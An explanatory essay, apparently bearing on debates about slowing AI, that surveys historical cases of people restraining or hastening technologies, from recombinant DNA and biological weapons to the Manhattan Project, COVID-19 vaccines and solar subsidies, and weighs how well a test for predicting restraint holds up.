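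Sometimes the engineering is harder than forecasters expect. In April 2019 Elon Musk predicted that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. By 2022 companies had spent roughly $100 billion on driverless cars but ran only a few small services. Driverless taxis now carry passengers in several American cities, but the technology took longer to arrive than optimists predicted.

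A failed forecast can also reduce funding for the technology it promised. In 1965, the year of Moore's article, the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Progress fell far short, and sponsors lost patience. The British government cut its support for AI research after a critical report in 1973. Moore's forecast was easier to fulfil because companies could sell each new generation of chips within a few years and use the profits to develop the next. AI researchers had little to sell in the meantime, and they needed computers far more powerful than any that existed by Simon's deadline.

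## Cases in which people slowed a technology

A technology can come late because the engineering is hard or because people hold it back. In their essay for Mechanize, Barnett and colleagues argue that people can easily restrain a technology if it has substitutes that work about as well for nearly the same price. People may also go without a technology that would take decades to bring benefits, which is how they explain the absence of human clones. But if a technology offers "quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages", they expect any attempt to prevent it to fail.

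They count a restraint as a failure if somebody eventually develops the technology, however late. A ban that collapsed after 20 years would therefore count as a failure, even if it had delayed the technology for most of that time. For each case, it matters both whether the restraint lasted and how long it delayed the technology.

| What people restricted | Who restricted it | How long | Enforcement | What ended it |
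|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some recombinant DNA experiments | Biologists, then the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) | Pause from July 1974 to February 1975, strict rules from 1976 | Pressure from colleagues, then conditions on grants | Safety rules replaced the pause, and the NIH began to relax them in late 1978 |
| Human cloning and heritable gene editing | Many governments and scientific bodies | Since the late 1990s | Criminal law, funding bans, loss of reputation | Still in force in most places |
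| Civilian supersonic flight over US land | Federal Aviation Administration | From 1973 | Aviation law | President Trump ordered the agency to repeal the ban in June 2025 |
| Ozone-depleting chemicals | Nearly every government, under the 1987 Montreal Protocol | Since 1989 | Production limits and trade bans | Still in force |
| Biological weapons | Parties to the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention | Since 1975 | No inspections | Still in force |
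| Experiments that could make flu, SARS and MERS viruses more dangerous (gain-of-function research) | US government | October 2014 to December 2017 | Withheld federal funding | Case-by-case review replaced the pause |
| Export of British textile machinery | Parliament | 1774 to 1843 | Customs seizures and fines | Smuggling, emigration of skilled workers, then repeal |
| Export of strong encryption | US government | Until 2000 | Export licences | Software spread online, companies lobbied, and officials relaxed the rules |

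### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different species and copy it inside bacteria. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) traces the first act of restraint to Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford. Mertz planned to put genes from SV40, a virus that can cause tumours in animals, into the bacterium *E. coli*. When she described the plan at a summer course in 1971, her instructor, Robert Pollack, objected that *E. coli* lives in the human gut and might spread a cancer gene. Mertz dropped the experiment, and Berg suspended that line of work the following winter.

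By June 1972 Mertz had found an easy way to join the two kinds of DNA. She had made molecules that could in theory copy themselves inside bacteria, but she destroyed them. In March 1973 Stanley Cohen, who worked down the hallway, and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco, used the same technique to copy joined DNA in bacteria, without using a tumour virus. If Mertz's molecules would have worked, her restraint delayed the first gene cloning by about nine months. It also meant that she lost the credit to Cohen and Boyer, who became the legal inventors.

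In July 1974 Berg and other leading biologists, including Cohen and Boyer, published a letter asking colleagues to put off two kinds of experiment, and the whole field paused. One kind gave bacteria new resistance to antibiotics, and the other joined genes from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. In February 1975 a conference at Asilomar, California, replaced the pause with precautions matched to each experiment's risk, though it still ruled out some experiments. The NIH turned these precautions into guidelines in 1976. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* (Cassata and de Chadarevian, 2025) shows that the European Molecular Biology Organization helped to shape the rules in both the United States and Western Europe, so American biologists did not have to fear that everyone abroad would carry on without them.

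Some scientists thought the precautions were not worth the delay. At an earlier meeting in 1973, Francis Black of Yale said they would put off progress against cancer, and that the deaths of five or ten people might be a small loss compared with the lives the research would save. Imperiale and Casadevall (2025) write in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* that, in hindsight, the fears expressed at Asilomar appear to have been greatly overstated. They also report that private companies voluntarily followed the NIH guidelines, which bound only institutions that received NIH money.

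Some scientists broke the NIH rules. An observer in Boyer's laboratory wrote that among the young scientists "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules". In early 1977 a UCSF team racing to clone the rat insulin gene used a plasmid, a small ring of DNA, that the NIH had not yet certified. The team learned of the breach on 4 February but kept working with the clones for about a month. It then destroyed the clones and published a version of the experiment that used a certified plasmid. Some people later suspected that the published experiment had not happened as described, because the team had finished it only three weeks after the NIH certified the plasmid.

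The race for human insulin shows how researchers can work around a restriction. The guidelines required the highest level of laboratory containment for cloning the natural human gene. Boyer, who had co-founded Genentech in 1976, avoided this requirement by hiring chemists to build an artificial version of the gene, which the rules did not cover. Genentech's bacteria made insulin in September 1978, and the drug reached American patients in 1982. One of the chemists, Arthur Riggs, later said that the controversy had changed the company's plan.

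The delay varied with the kind of research. Experiments with tumour viruses were probably delayed by between seven months (the length of the formal pause) and about four years (the time from the letter until the NIH began to relax its rules). Insulin was probably delayed by less than a year, and may not have been delayed at all, because the artificial gene worked so well. These estimates are rough because no comparable group of scientists worked without restrictions.

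Biologists held back even though they thought the technique was promising. The *Summary statement of the Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA molecules* (1975) acknowledged that it had no practical applications yet but expected significant ones. Stanford applied for a patent during the pause. But the restrictions were narrow, and researchers could do other valuable experiments in the meantime. They gave up some uses of the technology for a while, which is much easier than abandoning it entirely.

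### Biological weapons

In November 1969 President Nixon ended the American programme to develop biological weapons. His advisers thought that nuclear weapons already deterred attacks, that germs were unreliable on the battlefield, and that American research might show poorer countries how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction. The Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing, producing and stockpiling such weapons, opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in March 1975. According to Imperiale and Casadevall, it has 188 parties but no verification system, partly because biological weapons programmes are harder to identify than nuclear ones.

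The Soviet Union helped to draft the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly expanded its own weapons programme. From about 1973 it built up Biopreparat, a network of institutes that appeared to do civilian research. The whole programme employed tens of thousands of people at its height. They worked on antibiotic-resistant plague and anthrax, and on smallpox for use in missiles. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Officials blamed contaminated meat. A senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992.

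The Biological Weapons Convention did not delay the development of more dangerous biological weapons before 1992, because the Soviet Union kept developing them. The United States' 1969 decision to renounce biological weapons has lasted 57 years. No one knows how many other countries would have built such weapons without the treaty. Imperiale and Casadevall point out that there is no documented case of one state attacking another with a biological agent since the treaty took effect. This is only weak evidence that the treaty worked, because such attacks were already rare.

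The United States gave up biological weapons and the Soviet Union kept them, although both had nuclear weapons as a substitute and faced the same rival technology. Barnett and colleagues could attribute the American decision to the substitute, but their test can't explain why the two countries decided differently. The test is better at explaining the treaty's main weakness, since a state that believes a weapon is valuable has a strong reason to cheat when nobody can inspect its laboratories.

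### Nuclear power in the United States and France

France built most of its reactors to a design licensed from the American company Westinghouse, so France and the United States started with much the same technology. In 1974, after the price of oil quadrupled, the French government launched a huge programme of reactor building. Nuclear power's share of French electricity rose from less than a tenth to about three quarters by 1990. In the United States, nuclear power's share reached about a fifth and stayed there.

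American reactors became much slower and more expensive to build. *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* (Pielke, 2026) reports that American plants completed in the 1960s took 40 to 60 months, while by the late 1970s the same types of reactor routinely took 150 to 200. Construction costs rose from about $1,000 per kilowatt to nearly $11,000 for some plants, in 2010 dollars. France's main series of reactors typically took 65 to 90 months, and their cost rose only modestly.

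Part of the difference came from American safety rules. The number of federal regulatory guides for reactors grew from 21 in 1971 to 143 in 1978, and builders sometimes had to tear out finished work to comply. In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Reactors under construction at the time had a median cost 2.8 times that of earlier ones and took 2.2 times as long. American utilities also bought many different designs from four competing manufacturers, so builders learned less from one plant to the next. In France, a single state-owned utility, Électricité de France, ordered the same design repeatedly.

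Pielke concludes that the rise in American costs was a policy choice. That is partly right, but officials who tightened safety rules were not necessarily trying to slow nuclear power, and nobody chose the other important cause, slower growth in demand. Rhodium Group's *Nuclear Energy Renaissance* (2025) gives average growth in American electricity demand as 7.3 percent a year in the 1960s, 4.6 percent in the 1970s and 2.8 percent in the 1980s. A utility that planned in 1970 for the old rate to continue would have expected demand to almost triple by 1985, but at the actual rates it grew only 1.8-fold. Utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they ordered from 1974 to 1978.

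Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"*, note that 40 percent of American cancellations came before Three Mile Island. They also dispute Pielke's cost data, which come from *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016). That paper examined 349 reactors in seven countries and found no inherent tendency for costs to rise. Koomey and colleagues reply that South Korea is the only country in the data where costs fell in the modern era, and that nobody has independently audited its figures. They add that the data leave out interest during construction, which matters greatly when a plant takes a decade to build. They estimate that the French programme cost €106 billion, not €73 billion. This correction of about 45 percent is large, but far too small to remove the contrast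 with the American rise of up to tenfold.

The most ambitious estimate of the delay is in Peter Lang's *Nuclear Power Learning and Deployment Rates; Disruption and Global Benefits Forgone* (2017). Until about 1967, American construction costs fell by 23 percent with each doubling of the world's cumulative nuclear capacity, but after that they rose by 94 percent with each doubling. If the early rate had continued through the next four doublings, costs in 2015 would have been about a third of their 1967 level and, in most of the countries studied, about a tenth or less of their actual level. Lang concludes that the reversal has delayed progress by about half a century so far, and that faster construction could have prevented up to 9.5 million deaths from burning coal and gas.

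This estimate depends on early trends that probably could not have lasted. Koomey and colleagues object that the first reactors were small demonstration plants and that the next group, which utilities bought at fixed "turnkey" prices from 1964 to 1967, was also unusual. Manufacturers lost money on many of those contracts, so the prices understated what reactors cost. The reversal also began more than a decade before Three Mile Island and before most of the new rules. Lang does not try to identify its causes.

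American nuclear plants of the late 1970s took roughly 7 to 13 years longer to build than those of the 1960s, though some of that was because reactors had grown larger and utilities no longer needed them so soon. The delay in nuclear power's spread is harder to estimate. It could be about a decade if demand and cheap coal would have limited construction anyway, or five decades if Lang is right that costs would have kept falling. It is even less certain how much of that delay came from deliberate restriction.

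The test fits the contrast between the United States and France fairly well. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank, observes that other sources of energy are highly competitive in the United States and that the country, unlike France, has no national security reason to build reactors. France had little oil or gas and was running out of cheap coal. But Italy was also short of fuel, and it closed all its reactors after a referendum in 1987. It imported gas and French electricity instead. Whether a country has a substitute therefore depends partly on whether its neighbours kept the original technology.

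France also shows that a country can become slower at building reactors without deciding to. Its next reactor design was more complex, and much of the old expertise had gone by the time construction began in 2007. ITIF's *French Lessons* (2025) says planners expected the new reactor at Flamanville to take 54 months and cost €3.2 billion. It took 17 years to reach the grid, and ITIF's *Lessons From France's Nuclear Program* (2025) gives cost estimates ranging from €13.2 billion to €23.7 billion. French officials have since tried to streamline regulation, but according to ITIF nobody in France believes regulation is the only obstacle.

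### How well the test predicts

Supersonic flight is an easy case for testing whether people can slow a technology, because ordinary jets go to the same places more cheaply. The American ban closed routes such as New York to Los Angeles for half a century, but it may have delayed supersonic flight by much less than that. Concorde, which flew passengers across the Atlantic from 1976 to 2003, used several times as much fuel per passenger as an ordinary jet, and airlines had little interest in buying more.

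Human cloning and heritable gene editing also fit this pattern, since a child takes decades to grow up. According to *Trust in Science*, calls to ban heritable editing with CRISPR, a precise method of changing genes, followed much the same course as the recombinant DNA debate, in which scientists talked informally, published a call for restraint and then held a conference. In 2018 the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited as embryos, and a court sentenced him to three years in prison. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, finds it notable that countries have barely pursued these technologies even without an explicit agreement, though the technologies might make them more competitive. This restraint may be weakening, since several American start-ups announced plans in 2025 to work on editing embryos.

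Ozone-depleting chemicals fit the test only in hindsight. Manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, foams and spray cans because they were cheap, stable and safe to handle. When governments began to discuss limits, CFCs had no good replacement in many of these uses. The largest producer, DuPont, had stopped most of its research on alternatives around 1980, when new regulation looked unlikely, and resumed it in 1986 as an international agreement came closer. The move toward restriction thus helped create the substitutes that later made CFCs easy to restrict. Someone who applied the test in 1980 might have concluded that the world couldn't give them up.

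Britain's ban on exporting machinery eventually failed, as Barnett and colleagues say. Richard Arkwright opened his first water-powered cotton mill in England in 1771. Samuel Slater, who had learned the business as an apprentice, emigrated in 1789 and had similar machines spinning cotton in Rhode Island by the end of 1790. The technology took 19 years to reach the United States, even though it offered large and fairly quick profits. It is unclear how much of that delay the ban caused, because the United States was also short of capital and skilled mechanics. But Slater had to leave England secretly and rebuild the machines from memory, so the ban probably delayed American manufacturers by at least a few years.

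They also count encryption controls as a failure, saying that the controls collapsed within five years. The government did abandon the Clipper Chip, a device that would have let officials read encrypted messages. It also investigated Philip Zimmermann, who wrote a popular encryption program, but dropped the case in 1996 without charging him. Yet until 2000 American companies mostly sold weaker versions of their web browsers abroad. These used 40-bit keys, which have about a trillion possible values, and in 1995 a French researcher found one in eight days by trying possible values. Finding a 128-bit key, as used in the domestic version, would have taken 2⁸⁸ times as much work. The controls therefore delayed strong encryption for ordinary foreign users by perhaps five years, though determined users could easily get it elsewhere.

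Barnett and colleagues' main example of failed restraint is nuclear weapons, which nine countries now have. But Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, reports that governments undertook or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. Barnett and colleagues could reply that many of these countries had American or Soviet protection instead of weapons of their own. That is reasonable, but it means that even the most powerful weapon in history had a substitute for those countries. Governments created that substitute deliberately, through alliances, and the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty added inspections.

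The test is fairly good at identifying technologies that the whole world is unlikely to give up. It is much worse at predicting what a particular country will do, and it doesn't predict delays at all, though restraint that eventually failed often still delayed a technology by years.

### Valuable technologies that few people pursued

Grace led AI Impacts, a research group whose *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* has looked for cases in which people resisted a valuable technology. The project counts a case only if someone had reason to expect a large gain from the technology but held back because of harm to others or ethical concerns, not because of a risk to themselves.

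AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* describes three possible cases, including nuclear power and geoengineering. Geoengineering is deliberate intervention in the climate, for example by spraying particles high in the atmosphere to reflect sunlight. It might bring benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year at a thousandth of the cost, yet opposition from scientists and activists has stopped even small experiments. Critics say that nobody has shown the method to be safe, though showing this would require research.

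The third candidate is the human challenge trial, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Such trials might have brought COVID-19 vaccines forward by more than a month and saved many thousands of lives. Most of that benefit would have gone to the public, which weakens the case as a counterexample to the test, even though there was no better substitute for a vaccine in 2020 and the benefit would have been immediate. A vaccine company could sell every dose it made without such a trial, and running an unapproved one might have destroyed its reputation.

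AI Impacts' biggest reason to doubt its own cases is that it can't tell whether the temptation was closer to $10 billion or $1 trillion, because it is unclear who would have collected the gains. The test should refer to the advantage that a particular company or government could keep, because a technology that is enormously valuable to the world can still be easy to stop if nobody able to build it would gain much.

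Regulators also have an incentive to slow new technology. They take the blame if they approve something that goes wrong, but get little credit for approving something useful and little blame for blocking it. Grace's example is the vaccine against group A streptococcus, a bacterium linked to about 500,000 deaths a year. The US Food and Drug Administration stopped human trials of such vaccines from the 1970s until the 2000s, after an early trial appeared to have harmed children. Companies in other countries could have continued the work, but few tried, probably because most of the people who die of the disease are poor.

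A valuable technology can come late even when nobody restrains it. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but no one made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939. Grace notes that about 300,000 Americans a year were dying of bacterial illnesses at the time. From cases like this she infers that economic forces are "feebler than commonly thought". Penicillin supports her view, but it was delayed because it was hard to purify and Fleming lacked the chemists to do it, not because anyone chose to wait.

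### Can anyone recognize a unique advantage beforehand?

Drago objects that Barnett and colleagues judge whether a technology's advantage was decisive by whether people developed it. The objection is fair as long as they give no way to measure an advantage in advance.

People have sometimes correctly predicted a technology years before it existed. In March 1940 the physicists Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, working in Britain, wrote that an atomic bomb would be "practically irresistible" as a weapon, five years before one was built. In May 1974 the *New York Times* reported that bacteria might one day make large supplies of insulin, and four years later bacteria made insulin.

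Experts have also been badly wrong. In the 1970s, a group of energy specialists projected that the world would have between 913 and 1,722 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 2000, but the actual figure was about 350. Many planners at the time thought oil was running out and saw no good alternative to nuclear power, so they might well have thought nobody could hold it back. Barnett and colleagues now use nuclear power as their example of a technology with ready substitutes. Soviet leaders made a different mistake, spending two decades and a great deal of money on biological weapons that they never used in war.

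A fair version of the test would require its user to name, before the outcome is known, the best substitute, its price, how long the new technology would take to bring benefits, and who would receive them. It would also need to allow for substitutes that appear because of a restriction, as they did for CFCs. Even then, Collingridge's point would apply, because the uses and rivals of young technologies are the hardest to foresee.

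### Technologies that left little trace

Any list of cases is also a biased sample. Few people have heard of "death dust", a radioactive powder for contaminating enemy territory that the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union considered and dropped. Edward Teller's proposed 10-gigaton bomb, about 670,000 times as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima, was never built either. *Paths Untaken* describes both and argues that people underestimate how often restraint succeeds because proposals that nobody built are little remembered. Maas has collected about 160 possible cases of delay, restraint or abandonment, many of which still need investigation.

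The bias can be large. Suppose people try to stop 100 technologies and succeed with 40. If historians record 90 percent of the failures but only 30 percent of the successes, they will know of 54 failures and 12 successes. Restraint will seem to work about 18 percent of the time instead of 40 percent.

Some technologies that seem to have been stopped by restraint may simply have been bad ideas, and the people who dropped them may have cited ethics or safety because those reasons sounded better. Nuclear-powered aircraft, another of Maas's examples, needed heavy shielding to protect the crew, and long-range missiles soon filled much of their intended role. Maas also attributes the decline of early electric cars to a feeling that petrol cars were more masculine, but the limited range of their batteries was probably at least as important. Without knowing how many of the 160 technologies would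 have worked, nobody can calculate how often restraint succeeds.

A list of laws would miss some delays because the restriction existed only in people's minds. According to *Paths Untaken*, English investors avoided mechanized sawmills for centuries because many people wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them.

Mirror life may leave a better record, because scientists called for restraint before anybody could make it. The proteins of every known organism consist almost entirely of left-handed amino acids, while the sugars in their DNA are right-handed. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that such bacteria might escape the immune defences of people, animals and plants, as well as the viruses that normally keep bacteria in check. They thought making one was at least a decade away. Several had worked towards mirror cells themselves.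 They recommended that nobody create mirror organisms, and that funding bodies not fund attempts to do so, unless strong evidence showed it would be safe.

The proposal not to build mirror bacteria resembles the 1974 letter on recombinant DNA, but it comes much earlier in the technology's development and has no planned end. It would still allow research on mirror molecules, which may make longer-lasting drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. Chemists can already make many of these molecules without a living mirror cell, so the technology has a partial substitute, and its own benefits are distant. For both reasons, restraint should be fairly easy according to the test of Barnett and colleagues. If someone builds a mirror bacterium soon, that would show the technology was harder to stop than the test implied. Otherwise, historians will still have a record of what the scientists gave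 up and when they expected to be able to build it.

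## Cases in which people hastened a technology

Years after penicillin was discovered, governments sped up its production because they wanted it for wounded soldiers. In February 1941 doctors in Oxford gave it to a policeman with a severe infection, who improved and then died when their supply ran out. By June 1944 American factories had made enough for the Allied troops who landed in Normandy. It is hard to say how much later the drug would have come without the war.

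### The atomic bomb

A crash programme to build an atomic bomb would have been hopeless in 1937, because nobody knew that uranium atoms could split. Physicists had been splitting them since 1934 but thought they were making heavier elements. The German chemist Otto Hahn discovered in December 1938 that the atoms were splitting. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) reports that within about a week of hearing the news, three physicists independently saw that each split might release neutrons that would split more atoms. By April 1939 a French team had published measurements showing that a chain reaction was possible. Most of the remaining work was engineering, although American chemists still had to discover plutonium, which they did in early 1941.

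Five major powers started atomic bomb programmes during the Second World War, but only the United States made a full commitment, and it began slowly. President Roosevelt backed the work after Albert Einstein signed a letter to him in August 1939. A badly run committee then oversaw it for most of the next three years. The committee's head, Lyman Briggs, filed away an important British report and did not show it to his scientists until a physicist from the British programme flew over to ask why nobody had replied. The United States spent $15 million on the bomb in the first three years and $1.8 billion in the last three. At its peak the Manhattan Project employed about one in a thousand Americans. It tested a bomb in July 1945, about three years after the army took charge.

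Money allowed the project to try rival methods at the same time. A uranium bomb is fairly simple, but it needs the rare isotope uranium-235, which is chemically identical to ordinary uranium and very hard to separate from it. Plutonium is easier to obtain, but a plutonium bomb needs a much more difficult trigger. The project developed both, and finished the first bomb of each kind within three days of the other. If n independent methods each have a probability p of working in time, the chance that at least one does is

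1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each method has a 40 percent chance of success, trying two raises the chance that at least one works to 64 percent, and trying three raises it to 78 percent. The gain is smaller if the methods share a weakness.

The project also used several ways of separating uranium, but it dropped the centrifuge, which later proved best. Scientific American's *An Alternate History of the Atomic Age* argues that engineers could have perfected the centrifuge with another six months' work, whereas the filters for gaseous diffusion, the method the project chose, took two more years. Ord agrees that wartime engineers could have made centrifuges work, and estimates that they are about 50 times as efficient as the alternatives. But teams in the Soviet Union and the United States got them working only after the war, so six months looks optimistic.

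The rival programmes give some idea of when the bomb would have come without the Manhattan Project, although Wellerstein (2014), in *A bomb without Einstein?*, warns against claiming to know how history would have gone if one thing had been different. Popp, de Klerk and Reed, in *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?*, conclude that a uranium bomb was technically and economically out of Germany's reach. The Soviet programme had only about 20 scientists in 1943 and tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after the Americans. By then the Soviets knew that a bomb would work, had detailed American designs from their spies, and had captured German uranium, which saved them about a year. Britain, whose scientists had helped to build the American bomb, tested its own in 1952.

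*Reflections on making the atomic bomb*, a post on LessWrong, estimates that without the Manhattan Project the bomb would have come several years later, and that several countries would have built it at about the same time. Four years is a reasonable minimum for the delay, since the Soviet Union took that long even with information from spies in the American project. Ten years is also plausible, especially if no government would have spent so much in peacetime.

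### COVID-19 vaccines

Chinese scientists published the genome of the new coronavirus in January 2020, and by December Britain and the United States had authorized a vaccine. New vaccines had usually taken 7 to 10 years, according to the America First Policy Institute's *Operation Warp Speed*, partly because companies ran clinical trials in sequence.

The US government announced Operation Warp Speed, its programme for hastening vaccines, on 15 May 2020. Gregory, in *Getting the facts right on Operation Warp Speed*, gives its projected cost as $18 billion and its target as 300 million doses, with the first ready by January 2021. Dartmouth's *Accelerating Innovation Based on Pandemic Lessons* explains that officials deliberately copied the Manhattan Project in pursuing several methods at once. They backed six vaccines of three types. Three had US authorization by the end of February 2021, a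 fourth got it in 2022, and two never did. A 2006 law allowed the government to sign contracts for several vaccines at once, according to *Public Health Emergency Preparedness After COVID‐19*.

The US government also bought doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. Suppose trials take nine months, and preparing a factory and making the first large batches takes eight. A company that waits for the trial results will have doses after 17 months, while one that does both at once will have them after nine. If the vaccine fails, the second company has to throw its doses away, but during a pandemic that risk is worth taking. *Operation Warp Speed what a deal*, an opinion piece from the time, put the cost of the pandemic to the United States at $15 billion a day, so ending it one day sooner would more than repay the $10 billion the government had invested by then.

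The same piece values the arrival of a vaccine in January 2021 instead of June at about $1.8 trillion. It assumes that Operation Warp Speed saved those five or six months, which probably exaggerates the programme's effect on the first vaccine. Pfizer and its German partner BioNTech finished first, and Pfizer took no US government money for development, although it had a large advance order. The programme probably made more difference to Moderna's vaccine, which came a week later in the United States, and to the number of doses available in early 2021. The worldwide emergency effort by companies, governments and regulators saved several years compared with the usual process, and Operation Warp Speed probably accounted for some months of that.

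That effort relied on decades of earlier research. The Pfizer and Moderna vaccines contain messenger RNA (mRNA), a molecule that carries instructions for making a protein, in this case the spike on the virus's surface. The immune system then learns to recognize the spike. In 1990 American researchers showed that mRNA injected into mice could make their muscles produce a chosen protein. But mRNA breaks down easily and can cause dangerous inflammation. Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman reported in 2005 that a small chemical change greatly reduced the inflammation. *Rapid growth in the COVID-19 era* stresses that other researchers spent decades developing lipid nanoparticles, the tiny fatty capsules that protect mRNA and carry it into cells. Research on SARS, a related disease that broke out in 2002, helped government scientists quickly identify the right target on the spike.

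BioNTech and Moderna had each existed for about ten years without selling a product. *Nurturing Deep Tech to Solve Social Problems* reports that BioNTech raised $270 million from investors in 2018 and lost about €180 million in 2019. If the virus had appeared in 2005, no amount of money could have produced these two vaccines within a year. The world might still have had some vaccine fairly soon, since the Chinese company Sinopharm used the much older method of growing the virus and killing it. Sinopharm's vaccine won approval in China in December 2020 but was less effective.

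People can also undo this kind of preparation. In August 2025 the US health department cancelled 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million. Chandrabhatla, Narahari and colleagues (2026) warn in *National Institutes of Health Funding for RNA Vaccine Research* that closer scrutiny of such funding could threaten decades of progress.

### What wartime research left behind

Researchers can measure the effects of a crash programme after it ends by studying the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), which organized most American military research in the Second World War. In *America, Jump-Started*, Gross and Sampat (2023) collected records of all 2,254 OSRD contracts, worth more than $9 billion in today's money. At the height of the war, the government funded the research behind nearly one in eight American patents.

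"America, Jump-Started," by Daniel Gross and Bhaven Sampat, compares US patenting from 1930 to 1970 across clusters in which the wartime Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) funded different shares of inventions in the 1940s. Each cluster is one field of technology in one county, such as communications in Middlesex County, Massachusetts. Patenting grew at similar rates in these clusters before 1940. In the heavily funded ones, it jumped during the war, fell back when the war ended, and then rose steadily. A cluster with twice the OSRD share had 20 percent more patents by 1960 and 30 percent more by 1970. The most heavily funded quarter produced 40 to 50 percent more patents a year by 1970 than clusters with no OSRD patents.

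In Middlesex County, where the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) ran the main radar laboratory, communications patents rose nearly thirtyfold during the war, then fell back to their prewar level. By 1965 there were more than ten times as many as before the war. New firms and inventors had moved in, and Gross and Sampat find that they contributed more to this growth than further work by the wartime inventors. Later government funding helped, but the growth did not depend on it.

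The main objection is that OSRD may have chosen fields that were about to take off anyway. Gross and Sampat reply that it chose projects for their usefulness in the war, and that it put the bomb ahead of advanced rockets because rockets looked like weapons for a later war. It also backed some failures, such as synthetic penicillin. A growing cluster may also attract inventors from elsewhere, so the comparison between places shows that the gap widened, but not how much the country gained. But American patenting grew faster than foreign patenting in the fields that OSRD had funded.

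Patents can't show how many years the research saved. In 1946 MIT said that five years of work on radar had advanced the field by 25 years. That would mean a gain of 20 years, but MIT was praising its own laboratory, and several other countries had radar too. The evidence is better that the research changed the direction of American invention, which shifted towards electronics and communications and stayed there.

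### Solar power

Governments hastened solar power much more gradually, mainly by paying people to use it. Drago considers renewable energy one of the best examples of deliberate acceleration, because governments and investors supported it for years before it could compete with coal.

This approach relies on the learning curve. The American aircraft engineer Theodore Wright proposed its usual formula, Wright's law, in 1936 after studying the cost of aeroplanes:

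C = C₀ (x/x₀)^(−b)

- x is cumulative output, the number of units that manufacturers have ever made.
- C is the cost of a unit at that point.
- C₀ is what a unit cost when cumulative output was x₀.
- b describes how strongly cost responds to output.

If cost is proportional to cumulative output raised to the power −b, each doubling of cumulative output cuts cost by a fraction 1 − 2^(−b), called the learning rate. *Charge Carrier Dynamics of Methylammonium Lead-Iodide Perovskite Solar Cells* (2016) gives a learning rate of about 20 percent for silicon solar panels over 35 years, which makes b about 0.32.

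If each doubling of cumulative output cuts cost by 20 percent, ten doublings bring it down to about 11 percent of its starting level. Ten doublings take about 50 years if cumulative output grows by 15 percent a year, but only 21 years if it grows by 40 percent. A policy that raised growth from 15 to 40 percent would therefore bring cheap panels forward by about 29 years. The learning rate matters as much as growth. If each doubling cut cost by only 10 percent, the same fall in cost would take 21 doublings, or about 44 years even with 40 percent growth.

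An industry's first doublings of total output require little production. If manufacturers have made one gigawatt of solar panels, they need to make only one more for the first doubling, but 512 for the tenth. A modest subsidy can therefore have a large effect early on. *Electricity in international comparison* (2025) explains that lower costs may then attract more buyers, whose orders lower costs again. This loop works only if making more of a product lowers its cost, which is more likely, according to the paper, for simple products like solar panels than for complicated ones. American nuclear plants, for example, became more expensive as utilities built more of them.

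Japan began subsidizing rooftop panels in 1994. In 2000 Germany introduced a feed-in tariff that guaranteed owners of new panels about 51 euro cents per kilowatt-hour for 20 years, several times the market price. Japan adopted a similar tariff in 2012, after the Fukushima nuclear accident, and sales there rose sharply. Hoppmann et al. (2014), in *Compulsive Policy Making*, show that German officials kept revising their tariff, often because it had changed the technology in ways they had not foreseen. Planners cannot predict such details, as Verdon argues, but these planners still hastened solar power.

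Chinese companies made most of the solar panels. Chinese cities began to offer these companies subsidies, tax breaks and cheap land in 2007. According to IGCC, a research institute at the University of California, China's central government first subsidized solar electricity nationwide in 2009, but a large domestic market developed only from 2012. Until then, Chinese manufacturers depended on foreign customers, many of whom bought panels because their own governments paid them to.

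*Demanding Innovation* (Gerarden, 2022) uses a model of competition among solar panel manufacturers to estimate the effect of subsidies to buyers. It estimates that without the subsidies, the world would have installed 51 percent less solar capacity from 2010 to 2015 if manufacturers had innovated just as much, and 78 percent less after accounting for the innovation that the extra sales encouraged. German subsidies led manufacturers to improve their panels, and 86 percent of the extra installation due to those improvements took place outside Germany. One country's subsidies can therefore speed up a technology worldwide, though its own citizens pay for them.

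Banares-Sanchez, Burgess and colleagues (2025), in *Ray of Hope?*, compared 43 Chinese cities that adopted solar subsidies with similar cities that did not, and found that solar patenting rose by 64 percent in the subsidized cities. They then used a model of the whole country to check whether cities had only taken business from one another, and estimated that the subsidies accounted for about half of the fall in solar prices.

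Panel prices fell by 91 percent from 2004 to 2019. If they had fallen by only half as much, panels in 2019 would have cost about 55 percent of their 2004 price, a level they reached in about 2009 or 2010. By this rough calculation, the cities' subsidies brought cheap panels forward by nine or ten years. The estimate depends heavily on the model and covers only part of what governments did.

ITIF's *The Impact of China's Production Surge on Innovation* (2020) argues that the surge of cheap silicon panels undermined promising alternative designs. The subsidies may therefore have sped up one kind of solar power while slowing others.

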